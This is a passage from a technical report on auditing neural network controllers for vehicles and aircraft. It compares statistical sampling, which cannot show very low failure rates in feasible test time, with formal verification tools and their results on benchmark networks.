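A bad approximation slows the method but does not make it unsafe, because the guarantee depends only on the random sample and the exact calculations. On three public test grids, the rate of overloads stayed within the chosen limit, and the method needed 29 to 75% fewer exact calculations.

A fixed cut-off based on past data did much worse. On two of the grids, between 50 and 86% of the skipped outages caused an overload once conditions had changed, compared with a limit of 15%. Adjusting the cut-off over time was not enough either. On the largest grid under stress, the approximation predicted no overload for 97% of a group of outages that all caused one, so no cut-off could separate safe outages from dangerous ones.

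An auditor could check a fleet of vehicles every month in the same way, but a stricter limit would require many more samples. At 95% confidence, a limit of 15% takes 19 clean samples and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. The vehicles' recorded runs also show how the network behaved in last month's traffic, whereas the grid operator examines outages that have not happened yet.

### Failure rates too low to test

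Requirements for aircraft and other life-critical systems can be as strict as one failure in a billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability that a system runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most r therefore takes ln(20)/r, or about 3/r, hours without a failure.

| Failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours | One vehicle | 1,000 vehicles | Simulation at 10 million times real time |
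|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days | 2 minutes |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years | 12 days |

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) makes the same argument for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single test system would take 10¹⁰ hours on average, or about 1.14 million years, to produce one failure, and 10,000 systems running in parallel would take about 114 years.

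They considered faster testing but doubted it would help much with real-time systems. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs per second and usually needs most of its computing power to process them, so tests could not run much faster than real time. Checking the answers can take even longer than running the tests.

Simulation weakens this part of the argument. If 10,000 processor cores each simulate driving at 1,000 times real speed, they cover 3 billion hours in 12 days. But the claim then depends on how accurate the simulator is. A dangerous situation that arises once in a million hours on real roads, but never in the simulator, could by itself cause 1,000 times as many failures as the requirement allows. To support the claim, the auditor would have to know that such omissions add less than one failure in a billion hours, which is as hard to test as the original requirement.

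#### Extrapolating from repairs

Engineers have also tried to predict reliability from how quickly it improves as they fix faults. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages of repair. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures predicts that the program would reach the required 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 23 repairs. Even if the line held over eleven more orders of magnitude, finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

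Even if a network departs from the reference policy less often after each round of retraining, the auditor still needs fresh samples of the final network.

#### What prior evidence and a fallback can add

An auditor who has no opinion about the failure rate before the test, and so treats all rates as equally plausible, can give only even odds that t hours without a failure will be followed by another t. More generally, the probability of another s hours without a failure is t/(t + s).

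Good prior evidence changes the result. Suppose a design review justifies 90% confidence that the network never departs from the reference, and the auditor considers all departure rates from 0 to 1 equally plausible if it does. After 2,995 clean runs, the probability of a departure in the next run is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸.

This result depends mostly on the prior evidence and is sensitive to its details. If an imperfect network would instead depart once in 100,000 runs, the same 90% and the same clean runs give a probability of about 10⁻⁶, some 80 times as high, because 2,995 runs can hardly distinguish such a network from a perfect one.

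A run-time fallback can support another part of the claim. If the network departs from the reference policy at most once in 1,000 hours, and the fallback fails to correct at most one departure in a million, the combined failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. The fallback must be that reliable in the situations where the network departs. If one departure in 1,000 comes from a sensor error that also misleads the fallback, the failure rate is about 10⁻⁶ per hour. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to systems that combine several separately written programs. At such low failure rates, experiments cannot confirm the usual engineering assumption that the programs fail independently.

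Many requirements are less strict. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that measuring it helps to show that engineers have reduced a system's risks as far as reasonably practicable. Ashmore does not expect standards to make measurement an explicit objective, because it will not be practical for every system. A developer who only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk.

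The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for failure rates. For functions that run continuously, the lowest of its four integrity levels requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and the highest requires fewer than 10⁻⁸. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles could accumulate the failure-free hours needed for the lowest level in under two weeks, but would take about 34 years for the highest.

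### Checking every state instead of sampling

A proof about the network itself needs no sampling distribution or confidence level. If it shows that the network never departs from the reference in the safe region, the departure rate is zero under every distribution of states in that region.

#### Checking a network against a proved envelope

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced the method used to exhaustively search the highway network. If the verifier finds no forbidden action anywhere in the safe region, the control envelope's safety proof also covers the network, for runs of any length.

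In the braking example, the verifier would look for a distance and speed with

v²/10 ≤ d < v²/10 + 0.1v

at which the network coasts. The term v² causes a difficulty, because efficient network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The algorithm, called Mosaic, encloses the curve between straight line segments and splits the problem into linear queries. Some of the counterexamples it finds may lie in the gap between the segments and the curve, so it checks them with exact arithmetic. This is affordable because the networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Around each counterexample, the whole network reduces to one linear formula.

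Teuber and colleagues applied the method to vertical collision avoidance networks with 270 neurons each, using a separate network for each previous piece of advice. They analysed eight cases in which the other aircraft flies level. They proved two of them safe, in 17 and 21 minutes. The other six took 3.7 to 5.5 hours each, and the analysis found 5,259 to 49,428 regions with unsafe advice in each. In one example, the network first outputs advice to climb and then reverses it, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

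The analysis left out the network's "clear of conflict" output. A less complete search with climbing or descending intruders also found unsafe advice in the two cases that were safe for level flight.

A network trained to steer an airship in changing winds performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of the state space, because certain unlikely winds could make it fail. Simulation with typical winds would rarely have shown these failures.

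Formally verifying the network can take time exponential in the number of neurons, and it still depends on most of the audit's other premises. The installed network must be the verified one, the model must be faithful, and the envelope's proof must be valid. The verifier must also be correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) notes that network verifiers are complex programs that have suffered from errors and numerical imprecision.

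#### Bounding the probability of failure

A search for forbidden actions does not show how likely a failure is. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian et al., 2021) computes an upper bound on the probability of failure starting from each part of the state space, without using a reference policy.

They divide the space into cells and use a network verifier to list every action the network might choose in each cell. They split any cell with more than one possible action, down to a minimum size, so most of the small cells lie along the network's decision boundaries. To save time, they first evaluate the network at each cell's corners. If a braking network coasts at 43 m and 19.9 m/s but brakes at 41 m and 20 m/s, they can split a cell that has both points as corners without running the verifier.

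The method then applies value iteration to the cells, assuming the worst action possible in each cell and the worst cell each outcome could lead to. The result can overestimate the probability of failure but not underestimate it, provided the verifier and the model are correct. Cells that are too coarse can make the bound useless, as cells 1 m/s wide did in the safety game. Smaller cells can be used, but their number grows quickly with the number of state variables. The method also requires each action to have a finite number of possible outcomes, such as a brake command that either works or fails.

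*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of failure from the worst starting state, for runs of any length. The algorithm groups states by which linear conditions they satisfy and adds conditions where the grouping is too coarse. The experiments used planning tasks such as stacking blocks, with networks that had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons.

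The algorithm reduced the gap between the bounds to 0.05 in 16 of 32 cases within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. For one network, it bounded the probability of failure between 0.17 and 0.19 after about two hours. On all four cases of a transport task, it established only that the probability was at least 0.1. General-purpose probabilistic model checkers solved just one of the 32 cases.

None of the 16 networks was close to safe. Ten had a failure probability of at least 0.95, and the lowest was near 0.18. The experiments therefore don't show whether the method could prove a bound on failure probability such as 0.001.

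#### The 2026 verification competition

Another group of tools computes every state a system can reach within a fixed time from a given set of starting states. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports how four such tools performed on 12 benchmark systems with neural controllers.

All four tools proved that a car with neural cruise control keeps a safe distance when the car in front slows down, each in at most 3.2 seconds. But the proofs cover only 5 seconds of driving, with the controlled car starting at between 30 and 30.2 m/s. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, one tool needed 33 seconds, another needed 58 minutes, and a third gave no conclusive result.

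Nobody solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, although its network has only two hidden layers of 256 neurons and the simulations looked safe. For a pole balanced on a cart, the only successful tool had to reduce the range of each of the four starting variables to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of starting states. The returning tools could solve essentially the same benchmarks as in 2025.

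One disagreement between the tools came from timing. Three tools proved that a network keeps a pendulum within its limits when the network makes a decision every 0.05 s. The fourth modelled the network as acting continuously and found a violation. A proof about a network therefore depends on an accurate model of time as much as a simulation does.

| Work | Networks | Result | Time per solved case |
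|---|---|---|---|
| Teuber and colleagues | 270 neurons | two cases proved safe, six unsafe | 17 minutes to 5.5 hours |
| Vinzent and colleagues | two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons | 16 of 32 cases finished | 18 seconds to 10.6 hours |
| Sasaki and colleagues | at most 1,000 neurons | docking unsolved, cart and pole solved only for a smaller starting set | under a second to 58 minutes |

Precise analysis becomes computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by computing both which states the system can reach from the start and which states can lead to a collision or are certain to lead to the goal. According to the paper, industry widely uses sampling because it scales well.

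#### Choosing between proof and sampling

An exhaustive check is the better choice for the braking network. The network has two inputs and a simple formula as its reference, so a verifier should be able to cover every state. An exhaustive check is also better for other small networks with a proved envelope, especially if a single departure could be fatal.

Sampling is more practical if the network is large, has many inputs or is available only as a program that the auditor can run. It also suits slow reference programs, such as a predictive controller, because the auditor needs only their outputs at the sampled states. If the environment is random but has few variables, the method of Katz and colleagues can bound the probability of failure directly.

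An auditor can also combine proof with sampling. Suppose a verifier proves that there are no departures in regions with 99% of the weight but runs out of time on the rest. To show an overall departure rate of at most 0.001 per decision, the auditor then needs to show a rate of at most 0.1 in the remaining 1%. That takes 29 clean samples instead of 2,995. Because the proved regions have no departures under any distribution, a later change in conditions matters only if it puts more weight on the unproved regions or changes the distribution within them.
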